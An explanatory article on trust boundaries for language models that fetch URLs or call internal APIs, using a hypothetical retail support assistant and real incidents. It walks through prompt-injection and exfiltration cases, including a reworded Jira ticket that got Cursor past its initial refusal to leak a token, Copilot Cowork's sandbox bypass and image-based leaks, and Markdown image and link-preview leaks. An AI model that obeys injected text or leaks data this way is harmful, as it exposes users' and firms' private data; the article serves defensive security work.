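# Trust boundaries for language models that fetch URLs or call internal APIs

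## What a trust boundary is, and what changes when a model chooses the request

A trust boundary is a line in a computer system where data or requests pass between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees, and where the owner should check them. The login page of a bank's website is at one, because anyone can type into it but very little of what they type should reach the accounts behind it. Security engineers have long drawn these boundaries around programs, machines and whole networks, but language models with access to tools make them harder to draw. A program that uses such a model can fetch a web page or query a company's database because of text the model has just read, and a stranger may have written that text. This is a model-initiated request, which means a network request where a language model's output affects whether it is made, where it goes or what it contains.

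An online retailer might use a language model for customer support. The assistant reads customers' tickets and has a fetch tool, a function that retrieves the page at a given URL and returns its text. The retailer added the tool so that the assistant could follow links in tickets, such as a link to a carrier's tracking page. The tool runs on a server that the retailer rents from a cloud provider. The assistant can also look up purchases and deliveries through the retailer's orders API, which is an internal API, a service that only the retailer's own programs should call.

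### Zones, forged requests and leaks

Most of the vocabulary for securing this assistant predates language models. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program assumes is trustworthy on the other. Validation code checks data so that it can cross the line. In the support system, one trust boundary lies between the web form where customers type and the database that stores their tickets.

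A trust zone is a group of machines or services that get the same level of trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards agency NIST, compares it to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the security checkpoint and is treated alike. Because the checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, the paper recommends making the zone behind it as small as possible. If the orders API answers any machine on the firm's private network without checking which program is calling, or for whom, the whole network is one large trust zone.

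Server-side request forgery (SSRF) exploits such a zone. The attacker makes a server send a request to a place that the server can reach and the attacker cannot. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, from a reference site for web developers, gives the example of a site that fetches an image from any URL a visitor provides. A visitor who provides an address on the company's intranet gets back a file that no outsider could have requested directly. Even when the site returns nothing, the status code or response time can reveal something about the machine at that address. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), part of an industry list of the main web security risks, points out that a firewall around the intranet does not prevent this. The request comes from the company's own server, which the firewall already lets through.

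Cloud hosting gave SSRF an especially valuable target, the metadata endpoint. This is an address inside a cloud machine that returns information about the machine, often including temporary credentials. A program on the firm's server might use it to get the keys for reading the firm's stored files. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* states that those credentials have whatever permissions the customer has given the machine's role. The same page warns customers not to expose them through services that "make HTTP calls on your behalf", such as proxies, page validators and some XML processors. A fetch tool also makes such calls, so the warning applies to it too.

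Exfiltration is getting private data out to someone who should not have it. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) uses a definition from a NIST standard, the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". If the support assistant requested a page from an outsider's website and the URL contained a customer's home address, that request alone would be exfiltration, whatever the website sent back.

Egress filtering restricts which outside destinations a machine may contact. The firm might let its support server reach two parcel carriers' websites and nothing else on the internet. Administrators usually do this with firewall rules on the machine itself or on the network link, as MITRE's *Outbound Traffic Filtering* explains. *Ingress & Egress Filtering*, guidance from the Irish government's National Cyber Security Centre, presents the practice mainly as a courtesy to other organisations, since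 it keeps malware and forged traffic from spreading out of an infected network. For the support assistant, the main purpose is instead to stop the firm's own data from leaving.

### How a tool call works

A language model produces text and cannot open a network connection. Another program, the harness, does everything the model appears to do on a network. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that builds its input and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Suppose a customer writes that a parcel has not moved for a week and includes a link to the tracking page.

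1. The harness builds the model's input. It combines the firm's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes, and the text of the ticket.
2. The model emits a structured call, consisting of the name of a tool and its arguments. Here it names the fetch tool and gives the URL of the tracking page.
3. The harness reads the call and executes it. The firm's server contacts the carrier's website and receives the page.
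4. The harness adds the page's text to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model, which either emits another call or writes a reply to the customer.

The loop can run many times for one ticket. After reading the tracking page, the model may call the orders API for the delivery address, then fetch a second page, then answer.

The third step is the useful one for a defender because every model-initiated request passes through ordinary code before it leaves, and that code can inspect, change or refuse the request without the model's cooperation. The machine that runs the code also matters. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes tools that the customer's application executes from tools that run on Anthropic's servers, including one for fetching web pages. A fetch from Anthropic's servers starts outside the firm's network and has no privileged route to the orders API or the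 firm's metadata endpoint, whereas a fetch by the support assistant's tool starts inside the network.

The fourth step causes most of the trouble. It puts a page that anyone may have written into the same input as the firm's instructions, and the model's next call depends on all of it. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at eBay, calls this "context flattening", meaning that text of high and low privilege ends up in one sequence and the model has little means of treating them differently. MITRE's entry on trust boundaries classes mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure or message as a weakness, because programmers then lose track of what they have validated. In an ordinary program, they can fix this by keeping the data in separate structures. The harness of a tool-using model mixes the data on purpose, because the assistant needs both the user's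 question and the tracking page in its input to answer.

### Text that the model obeys

Prompt injection is text that a model is given as material to process but follows as an instruction. The name dates from 2022. That September, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) shared examples that Riley Goodside had published the day before. In the first, Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage from English into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the translation request and write a joke phrase instead, and GPT-3 wrote the phrase.

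Goodside typed both halves of that prompt, so no one was harmed. The support assistant is at risk from indirect prompt injection, which Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced and named in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that once an application retrieves documents for a model, an attacker doesn't need access to the application and can instead place text where the application is likely to pick it up. The attacker can put the text on a public web page for a model to retrieve, or send it directly, for example by email. In tests on Bing's chat service and on test applications built on GPT-4, they showed that the planted text could influence whether and how the model called other services. An attacker could use either route against the support assistant, since customers send it tickets and it fetches the pages they link to.

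Hostile text can also reach the model without anyone asking the assistant to read it. Lan and colleagues point out that some harnesses automatically preview every link and insert the page's title and description into the model's input. A customer who only links to an article may therefore bring in text that neither the customer nor the firm's staff ever see.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers it dangerous to compare the two attacks, as engineers new to prompt injection tend to do. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers can stop this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only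 predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from all the tokens before it. Developers can train a model to prioritise some passages, or mark others as data, and David C grants that such measures make an attack harder. But they add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have, so he warns that a complete fix may never come.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. The phrase alludes to Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority.

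The program at Tymshare was a compiler stored in a system directory. Users could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's team had also set it up to collect statistics in a file in the system directory, so they had given it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler held its licence and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

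Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse to write to the system directory, because some users had proper access to it, and a built-in list of sensitive files would go out of date whenever somebody added one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written but became wrong when the team gave the compiler a licence for a different purpose. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters", the user and the system, and had no way to specify whose authority it was using to open a particular file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. Users would give the compiler tokens for their own files, and would have no token to give it for the billing records.

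The support assistant's setup is much like the compiler's. The harness has the firm's authority to call the orders API, as the compiler had its licence. The customer supplies text, and the model is the part of the deputy that turns it into the name of something to act on, an order number or a URL. If the orders API checks only that the call comes from one of the firm's own programs, it makes the same check as Tymshare's operating system and can likewise allow a request that the customer had no right to make.

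The usual question about a confused deputy is whose authority it is using. Lan and colleagues identify one difference with a model, where we must also ask what that person meant. The customer did ask the assistant to read the tracking page, but the assistant cannot reliably tell the customer's request apart from instructions in the page.

### From a parameter to prose

In the image-fetching example, the attacker puts a URL in the site's URL parameter, and the server requests it. The attacker has to know that the function exists, what the parameter is called and what values it takes. The defender also knows where the dangerous value will arrive, and can check it there with a few lines of code.

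An attacker may give the support assistant only prose, and the model then selects the tool and writes the argument. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) recounts a very similar case that Sumit Shah made public in November 2025. A shop's chatbot extracted order numbers from customers' messages and passed them to a lookup function. The code didn't check that the order belonged to the person asking, and the order numbers were predictable, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. Web developers knew this flaw, called insecure direct object reference, long before chatbots, but triggering it with a plain English sentence was new. The fix is to search only the signed-in customer's orders.

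Researchers disagree about how much changes when a model chooses the request. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually doesn't introduce a new vulnerability. Instead, it carries an attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, such as a lookup function without an ownership check or a fetch function that accepts any address. They trace this pattern through eight classes of web vulnerability, including SSRF. If they are right, a security team can keep most of its existing methods and should treat the model's output as untrusted input.

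Lan and colleagues argue that SSRF through a model is "more powerful than its classical counterpart". The attacker does not need to know the interface, because the model already has the tool descriptions and writes a well-formed call itself. The attacker can also ask for complicated behaviour in ordinary language, and the same instructions may work on assistants with entirely different tools.

Neither paper's experiments test the strong form of this claim. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian state that in all their scenarios the attacker supplied the target URL and the model only relayed it. In the page that Lan and colleagues give as a representative attack, the planted text also names the destination, the attacker's own server, and leaves the model to fill in a secret from its context. Here the model did more than relay, because it completed the request with a secret the attacker did not know.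 But this is exfiltration, and it gives little evidence of whether a model would find an internal service that the attacker could not name.

The two positions are compatible because one is about where the flaw is and the other is about how much an attacker has to know. A fetch function that will contact the metadata endpoint is unsafe no matter who wrote the URL, and a check in the harness inspects the finished URL in either case. But a firm should no longer rely on outsiders not knowing its internal interfaces. A filter that searches incoming tickets for suspicious addresses may also find none, because the address may not exist until the model writes it.

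The comparison with older flaws such as SSRF is weakest when the call itself is valid. OWASP describes SSRF as occurring when an application fetches a URL without validating it, and validation requires a way to tell bad values from good ones. A request for a permitted web page, or for an order that exists, can pass every such check even though the customer never wanted it. Lan and colleagues write that the tool then behaves as designed, and the hard part is establishing whether the request came from the user's intent or from injected text. To estimate the damage without answering that question, David C advises treating the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools and APIs. For the support assistant, that means anything the fetch tool can reach from the firm's server and any order the orders API will return to it.

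## Listing the requests a model can cause, and what each can reach

Work on a system like the support assistant starts with a list of every way the model's output can cause a network request. The list of tools covers only the obvious ones, here the fetch tool and the orders API. Some requests come from machines unconnected to the tools, such as the customer's browser when it displays the assistant's reply.

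For each path, a defender needs the answers to four questions:

1. Which machine sends the request?
2. What can that machine reach?
3. Which credentials travel with the request?
4. Who sees the address requested?

The first three are familiar from work on SSRF. The fourth matters because a URL can carry data, and whoever runs the destination can read the full URL in the server's logs. *Web fetch tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, warns that website publishers may retain any parameters in a URL that Claude fetches.

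### Reaching inward and leaking outward

A request reaches inward when it gets to a protected service that the attacker could not contact directly, such as the metadata endpoint or the orders API. The severity depends on where the sending machine is on the network and what credentials it can use.

A request can leak private data to an outside server. The sender's position on the network hardly matters for this kind of leak, because almost any machine with an internet connection can contact an attacker's website. The damage depends on what private data was in the model's input when it wrote the address.

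A defence against one of these harms may do nothing about the other. If the fetch tool blocks every address on the firm's private network, it can't reach the metadata endpoint, but it will still send a customer's home address to a stranger's public website. If the firm blocks all outside websites, the model can still request somebody else's order from the orders API. Some attacks need both an inward request to put a secret into the model's input and an outward request to send it out.

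### Fetch tools

A fetch tool that runs on the model provider's servers, like Anthropic's, has no privileged access to the customer's network, so the customer's main worry is data leaking out. Anthropic warns of exfiltration wherever Claude processes untrusted input alongside sensitive data. It suggests that customers worried about this turn the tool off, cap the number of fetches, or restrict the tool to known safe domains.

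The provider has internal services too. In November 2025 OpenAI patched an SSRF flaw in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users tailor to a purpose. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI had not properly validated the URLs that users entered when they connected a custom GPT to outside services. The researcher Jacob Krut used this flaw to query the metadata service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, from inside OpenAI's systems. Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, reports that the flaw could have exposed Azure credentials. Because Krut supplied the URL, the case is evidence of what a provider's machines can reach, but it is little evidence of what a model would choose to request. When the provider's machines make the requests, the provider bears most of the risk from requests to internal services, and the customer still bears the risk from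 requests to outside ones.

When the operator runs the tool on its own server, as the retailer does, the operator is exposed to both harms. One version of LibreChat, an open-source chat application, had no default limits on which services its agents could contact. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-69222* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's cybersecurity institute, notes that agents could therefore reach LibreChat's own internal components, including the API it uses to retrieve documents.

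*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) is an individual's draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF. It concerns MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. According to the draft, if a server's fetch tool accepts any URL, a request can reach the metadata endpoint, services on the private network, and loopback services, which accept connections only from the machine they run on.

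An MCP server can also run on a user's laptop, where its requests can reach different things. The loopback services might include a developer's test database, and the private network might be the user's home network or an office network reached over a VPN. An ordinary laptop has no cloud metadata endpoint. The laptop's requests don't pass through the firewall around the company's cloud servers, and a team that inventories only its servers will miss them.

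### Browser agents and sandboxed code

A browser agent operates a web browser on a user's behalf. If it uses the user's everyday browser, its requests carry the cookies that keep the user signed in, and it can open whatever the user can open. Syed cites public bug reports that describe one browser-automation MCP server having access to both internal services and the user's signed-in sessions. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* (2025), a post by a browser security specialist, calls such an agent a confused deputy that a malicious page could direct to share the user's private data.

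An October 2025 entry in Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a test that the browser maker Brave ran on Fellou, an AI browser. Brave's team told Fellou to open a page they had written. Text on the page led Fellou to open the user's Gmail using the user's session, read the title of a recent email and send that title to another website in a URL. Willison could not tell from Brave's account whether Fellou's vendor had fixed the problem.

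Some assistants run code written by the model or supplied by a user, usually in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment meant to limit what the code can access. The inventory should record what the sandbox can reach in practice, because its description may be wrong. AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs Python for AI agents, had a "sandbox" network mode that still let DNS lookups out (BeyondTrust, 2026). DNS translates a website's name into a numeric address. A lookup can reach a name server that the domain's owner controls, so code can leak private data by putting it in the name it looks up, without making a web request. In December 2025, AWS told BeyondTrust, the security company that found the problem, that it would change the documentation and leave the behaviour alone. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS fixed the behaviour on 15 April.

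The same product shows why credentials need their own column. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that in some configurations the interpreter could inherit a role designed for other services. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could include read access to all the customer's files in Amazon S3 and full access to the service that holds their passwords and keys.

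A sandbox may also depend on a service outside it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks across a user's email, files and chats, runs code in a sandbox meant to block network access. A separate service with internet access copied files in and out and accepted a URL for each file. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, by the security company PromptArmor, explains that a script in the sandbox could supply its own URL to this service, which then made the request that the sandbox would have blocked. PromptArmor told Microsoft in June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw. The answer to the first question should therefore be the machine that finally contacts the destination, which may not be the one that runs the code. Bing was another such intermediary in SearchLeak, a 2026 attack on Microsoft 365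 Copilot that included an SSRF flaw in the search engine, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

### Images and link previews

Developers often miss two kinds of request because the model causes them without calling a tool. The first is a request for an image in the model's answer. Chat programs commonly display answers in Markdown, a formatting language in which images are included by URL, and the program requests each image's URL when it displays the answer. If injected text has led the model to write an image URL containing private data, the user's device sends out that data without the user clicking anything. The harness handles the answer as text and could remove the image, but a check that inspects only tool calls will let it through.

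ChatGPT's website had this flaw in 2023 because it would load an image from any host. Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, publicised Roman Samoilenko's demonstration of it that April. OpenAI received a report the same month but only began to mitigate the flaw in December, according to *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. After that, the web app checked with an OpenAI server that an image URL was safe before loading it.

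Rehberger welcomed the change but found gaps. Some images from arbitrary sites still loaded, so small amounts of data could still leak slowly. OpenAI had also put the call to the check in the web app, which left the iPhone app unprotected by it. Rehberger suggested running the check on the server, where it would cover every app. Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" because OpenAI could have blocked all images from external domains. Rules about exact addresses now control which images load.

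The screen that loads the image may belong to someone other than the user. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a mock application for checking bank customers, in which a filter blocked a malicious answer from being displayed and the application flagged the conversation for review. When a developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded the image, and the request for it carried out the customer's data. The contractor that screens OpenAI's bug reports closed the report as "not applicable" in December 2025, but OpenAI reopened it in January 2026 and said that a fix was under way. Because a log viewer can leak data this way, the inventory needs an entry for every screen that displays the model's text, including those only staff use.

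The second path is a link preview. When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack's servers fetch the page to show its title and picture. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do* pointed out in 2024 that Slack did this by default for messages from apps, including chatbots, so a chatbot could leak data just by posting a link. An app can prevent this by turning off link and media previews, using two settings sent with each message.

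It was still easy to overlook in February 2026, when PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported the same leak in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can talk to through messaging apps. OpenClaw's default configuration for Telegram left link previews on, so the data leaked as soon as the agent replied with a malicious link, without anyone clicking it. Users can fix this by turning off previews in OpenClaw's configuration file. A company's egress filter would help little, because the company's server contacts only the messaging service, which the filter has to allow.

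The main risk from images and previews is that they leak data to outside servers. A browser on an office network would also request an "image" from an intranet address, but the reply would go to the browser, not to the model or the attacker. The request could still do harm if loading a page changes something on the intranet service. An outside chat company's preview servers normally cannot reach the firm's private network.

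### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

Besides the sandbox flaw, Copilot Cowork had a leak that combined a tool call with a rendered image. Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork asked permission before it sent an email or posted in Teams, Microsoft's chat application. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) covered on 26 May, found that messages to the user's own account went out without approval. These messages could leak data even though the user was already allowed to read everything in them, because they could contain external images. Opening such a message in Teams or Outlook triggered a request to the image's host, which the attacker controlled.

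PromptArmor planted the injected text in a skill, a file of instructions that a user adds to Cowork. The text led the agent to put download links for the user's files into image URLs. The links were pre-authenticated, so anyone who obtained one could download the file. The attack worked in all five trials, and the agent's activity log never showed the content of the message.

PromptArmor described this as a design risk and listed mitigations for administrators, but no fix from Microsoft. Administrators can block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from obtaining the links, but their staff then can't download, print or sync those files, or open them in Word and Excel. PromptArmor's main advice was to cut back excessive permissions, because Cowork can read almost anything its user can.

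In December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three more leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Cowork belongs to. All three began with an email that the target did not have to open, because Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary request (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). The data left by three different routes: an image URL, a link to a saved file, and code that got past a documented block on outbound traffic. Closing any one of them would have left the other two open. Microsoft had patched all three leaks by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

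### The support assistant's inventory

PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) includes a table of nine channels through which that agent takes in text or acts, including easily forgotten ones such as calendar invitations. A table for the support assistant would be shorter. Suppose customers read its replies on the retailer's website, staff can review the same replies on an internal ticket screen, and the assistant posts summaries of difficult tickets to a staff Slack channel. Nobody has yet restricted any of these paths.

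| Path | Sending machine | What it can reach | Credentials | Who sees the address | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch tool | Firm's cloud server | Public web, private network, metadata endpoint | None attached, but the metadata endpoint may return the server's own | Owner of the site requested | Inward and outward |
| Orders API call | Firm's cloud server | Orders API | Firm's authority to read any order | The firm | Inward |
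| Image in a reply | Customer's device | Public web, customer's own network | Customer's cookies for the image's site, if any | Owner of the image's site | Mainly outward |
| Image on the ticket screen | Staff member's computer | Public web, office network | Staff member's cookies for the image's site, if any | Owner of the image's site | Mainly outward |
| Link preview in Slack | Slack's servers | Public web | None from the firm | Owner of the linked site | Outward |

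The firm can block the requests in the last three rows with little effort. It can strip images from the model's text before any screen displays it, turn off previews when the assistant posts to Slack, and show links as plain text instead of making them clickable.

The fetch tool is harder because the firm added it to read pages that customers choose. Moving it to the model provider's servers would remove the private network and the metadata endpoint from the first row, but data could still leak out through the tool.

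## Sorting inputs into trusted and untrusted, and where the sorting fails

The inventory lists the requests that the support assistant can cause. The firm also needs to know whose words can influence those requests. A natural way to start is to sort the model's inputs into trusted and untrusted, and to let only the trusted ones lead to anything dangerous. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Every input has a source, and the harness knows what it is.
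2. The firm can class each source as trusted or untrusted.
3. An input's class settles what that input may influence.
4. The system can keep the two classes apart while it works.

If all of this holds, a stranger's web page can never cause a request that the firm would regret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a 2025 Microsoft paper by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, gives a typical classification. It treats the user's messages, the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions and the results of corporate database searches as trusted. It treats the results of public web searches as untrusted. These labels are starting assumptions, and the paper's method accepts others.

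Sorting works fairly well in ordinary programs because developers can enforce it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes how they do this. An operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so the processor won't run incoming data as a program. Determined attackers still get around this rule, but it stops the simplest attacks. A browser usually loads each script from an explicit URL over an encrypted connection, so it can identify which site supplied the script. An ordinary program also has a fixed job. The developer of the retailer's order form knew that the order number would only be used to look up an order.

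### Internal records with outside authors

A harness can identify which tool returned a piece of text, but often not who wrote it. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025, demonstrates the problem with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Developers can connect Cursor through an MCP server to Jira, where software teams track their work. Many companies automatically copy tickets into Jira from customer support systems such as Zendesk. Anyone who emails the support address can therefore write a Jira ticket, even though Jira looks like an internal source.

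Zenity's researcher put instructions in a Jira ticket and asked Cursor to handle it. Cursor refused at first, but a reworded ticket got it to find an access token in the code repository and leak it. In another test, Cursor found dummy AWS credentials elsewhere on the computer and prepared to send them out. It stopped only because the researcher had left manual approval on. If copying between the systems also runs both ways, a comment that the agent adds to the Jira ticket may go back to the outsider who sent the email.

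Zenity reported this to Cursor on 27 June 2025. Three days later, Cursor replied that it was a known issue and recommended that users review each MCP server and keep to those that access trusted content. Willison considers that difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. The advice also relies on developers to judge which sources are trusted, the same judgement that had just failed, since a developer might well have considered Jira trusted. Zenity Labs more usefully recommends tracing the data sources behind every MCP server and checking whether any of them takes in text from outside. It also recommends turning off automatic approval by default.

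*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes how this sorting can fail at a support desk. Most organisations assume a clear boundary between the outsiders who submit tickets and the staff who handle them with privileged access. That boundary can break when a staff member asks an AI tool to summarise a ticket.

The retailer's orders API also mixes trusted and untrusted data. The firm's own systems write the dispatch date in an order record, but the customer typed the name, the address and any note to the driver, so a single label for the whole record would be wrong for some of it. Costa and colleagues let a tool label each field of its result separately, which would fix this if the firm knows who can write to each field.

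The user's messages are no safer to trust as a group. Chat models take input as a series of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. Anthropic's fetch tool allowed the model to fetch any URL that appeared in a user message, and Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, objected that applications often paste untrusted content into that message. The support assistant's harness sends every ticket as the user message. The customer who wrote the ticket is a stranger to the firm, and may have pasted in an email that only appears to come from the carrier.

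### Trusted for what, and for how long

The firm can't rely on one class per source, because whether the assistant should trust a text depends on what it is about to do with it. A shop's web page may be reliable about the shop's prices, but the assistant shouldn't take payment instructions from it. The carrier's tracking page is the best source on where a parcel is, but it shouldn't determine which customer's address the assistant looks up.

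In an example from Costa and colleagues, the policy for a messaging tool can require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient come from trusted text, while the message itself may draw on a web search. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a more general method, endorsement, which means treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The retailer could endorse only the delivery date on a tracking page, for use in a reply. Endorsement would still be needed if the page were digitally signed, because a signature proves where text came from but not that it is correct or safe to act on.

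There are also too few roles to express the different levels of trust between people. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the administrators, moderators and ordinary members of a group chat would all share the user role.

Trust also changes over time. ChatGPT's macOS app once had a flaw in its Memories feature, which keeps information about a user for later conversations. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a hostile document or website could plant instructions there, and the app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The text was untrusted when the app first read it but looked like the user's own preferences when the app loaded it again. A system that stores such text also needs to store its provenance, a record of where it came from and what influenced it. A domain's ownership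 can change too. In 2025, researchers registered an expired domain that Salesforce's security rules still allowed as a source of images.

### Who may influence, and who may learn

The word "trusted" often covers two properties, integrity and confidentiality. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) frames integrity as the question "what sources influenced this data?" and confidentiality as "who may observe this data?" Integrity bears on whether the system should act on the data.

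The answers vary independently, as four items from the support system show:

| | Anyone may read it | Only some people may read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the firm wrote it** | Published returns policy | Staff notes about suspected fraud |
| **An outsider may have written it** | Tracking page | Customer's ticket |

The ticket is harder to sort because it may contain instructions to the model and also contains somebody's home address. A firm that only marks it "untrusted" may guard against the instructions but forget to protect the address.

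When a model combines two pieces of data, their confidentiality and integrity labels combine in opposite ways. In the version Costa and colleagues describe, each label is a set of people. Only people who may read both originals may read the result, so its set of readers is the intersection of the originals' readers. Anyone who could have written either original may have influenced the result, so its set of writers is the union of the originals' writers. Suppose the assistant drafts a text from a fraud note that only support staff may read and a ticket that support staff and the customer may read. Only support staff may read the draft, so the assistant must not send it to the customer. The draft's possible writers are the staff and the customer.

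The harness checks each property separately. The integrity check allows a consequential action only if the model chose the action and its details based on trusted data. The confidentiality check lets data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The confidentiality check alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. Text on a tracking page couldn't get the fraud notes sent to a stranger, but it could still get the assistant to issue a refund if the assistant had a tool for that. The integrity check alone lets confidential data out as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision.

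A firm can also require a request to pass both checks or only one. *Flowsh* (2026) explains that if one is enough, data may go to someone who isn't on the list of readers, but only when no attacker could have influenced the decision. A support manager could then have the assistant send an order's details to a carrier's investigator, but the assistant couldn't do so after reading an outside page. Requiring both checks is safer, but it also blocks the manager's request.

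### One sequence inside the model

Even if the harness labelled every input correctly, the labels could still be lost in the context flattening that Lan and colleagues describe, because the model receives everything as a single sequence of text. The harness does mark each message with its role, and developers train models to heed the marks. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how much those marks affect processing inside the model.

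Ye and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical web text under different role marks, so the probes could learn only the effect of the marks. They then marked an entire conversation about gardening as the user's words, including passages of the model's own reasoning. The probes still gave those passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being the user's words. The researchers conclude that models judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, which an outsider can fully control even without access to the role marks.

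This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest level of confusion the probes measured to 70% at the highest.

### How far a label should spread

Because nobody can yet trace reliably which inputs shaped a model's output, the harness has to label the output by everything that went in. The cautious rule, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states for data in general, is that anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Suppose the retailer adopts this rule and allows only trusted text to lead to a call to the orders API. The ticket about the late parcel would go as follows:

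1. The harness loads the firm's standing instructions, and everything in the model's input is trusted.
2. The harness adds the ticket. A customer wrote it, so the input is now untrusted and the assistant can't look up the order. To get any work done, the firm makes an exception and trusts a signed-in customer's ticket for requests about that customer's own orders.
3. The assistant fetches the tracking page. The exception doesn't cover the page, so the input is untrusted again.
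4. The page shows the parcel in the wrong town, and the model calls the orders API to check the delivery address. The harness refuses, although the customer would have wanted the call.
5. The assistant posts a summary to the staff Slack channel. The summary is untrusted, and so is anything that another AI tool writes after reading the channel.

One untrusted web page causes everything after it to be labeled untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion" and warns that it defeats the purpose of tracking labels.

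The firm could instead treat whatever the model writes as trusted. The call in step 4 would then go ahead, even if hostile text on the tracking page had prompted it. An outsider's sentence could enter the model as untrusted, reappear in the model's summary as trusted, and pass every later check.

The retailer can avoid some of this by changing the sequence of steps. If the harness always looks up the customer's order before it fetches any page, the refusal in step 4 never happens. This sequence is better for integrity but worse for confidentiality, because the customer's address is already in the model's input when the page arrives, and injected text could get the model to leak it.

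David C relays a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that handles the ticket without a special exception. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A signed-in customer is entitled to see their own orders, so the assistant can look those up after reading the ticket. It still loses access to the orders API once it has read the tracking page, because an anonymous website has no privileges.

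Researchers are also trying to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues cite a method that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those messages alone, so the response need not inherit the other messages' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much the model's actions change when the harness removes an input, but considers labelling through a language model an open problem. Other designs track labels in code and keep untrusted text out of the main model's input.

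### When the user asks the model to follow a page

Suppose the customer asks the assistant to rebook a delivery by following the steps on the carrier's website. It can't do this if the harness or the model treats every web page as pure data, because the steps on the page have to influence what the assistant does.

In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) write, "A message is not inherently an instruction or data." Their example is an email from an outsider asking when a company's next model will come out. If the user asks the assistant to summarize new emails, the question is data to report. If the user asks it to respond to new emails, the question becomes a request to act on, and answering it could break a company rule against sharing project details. The email is identical in both cases, so no label that the harness attaches on arrival can be right for both.

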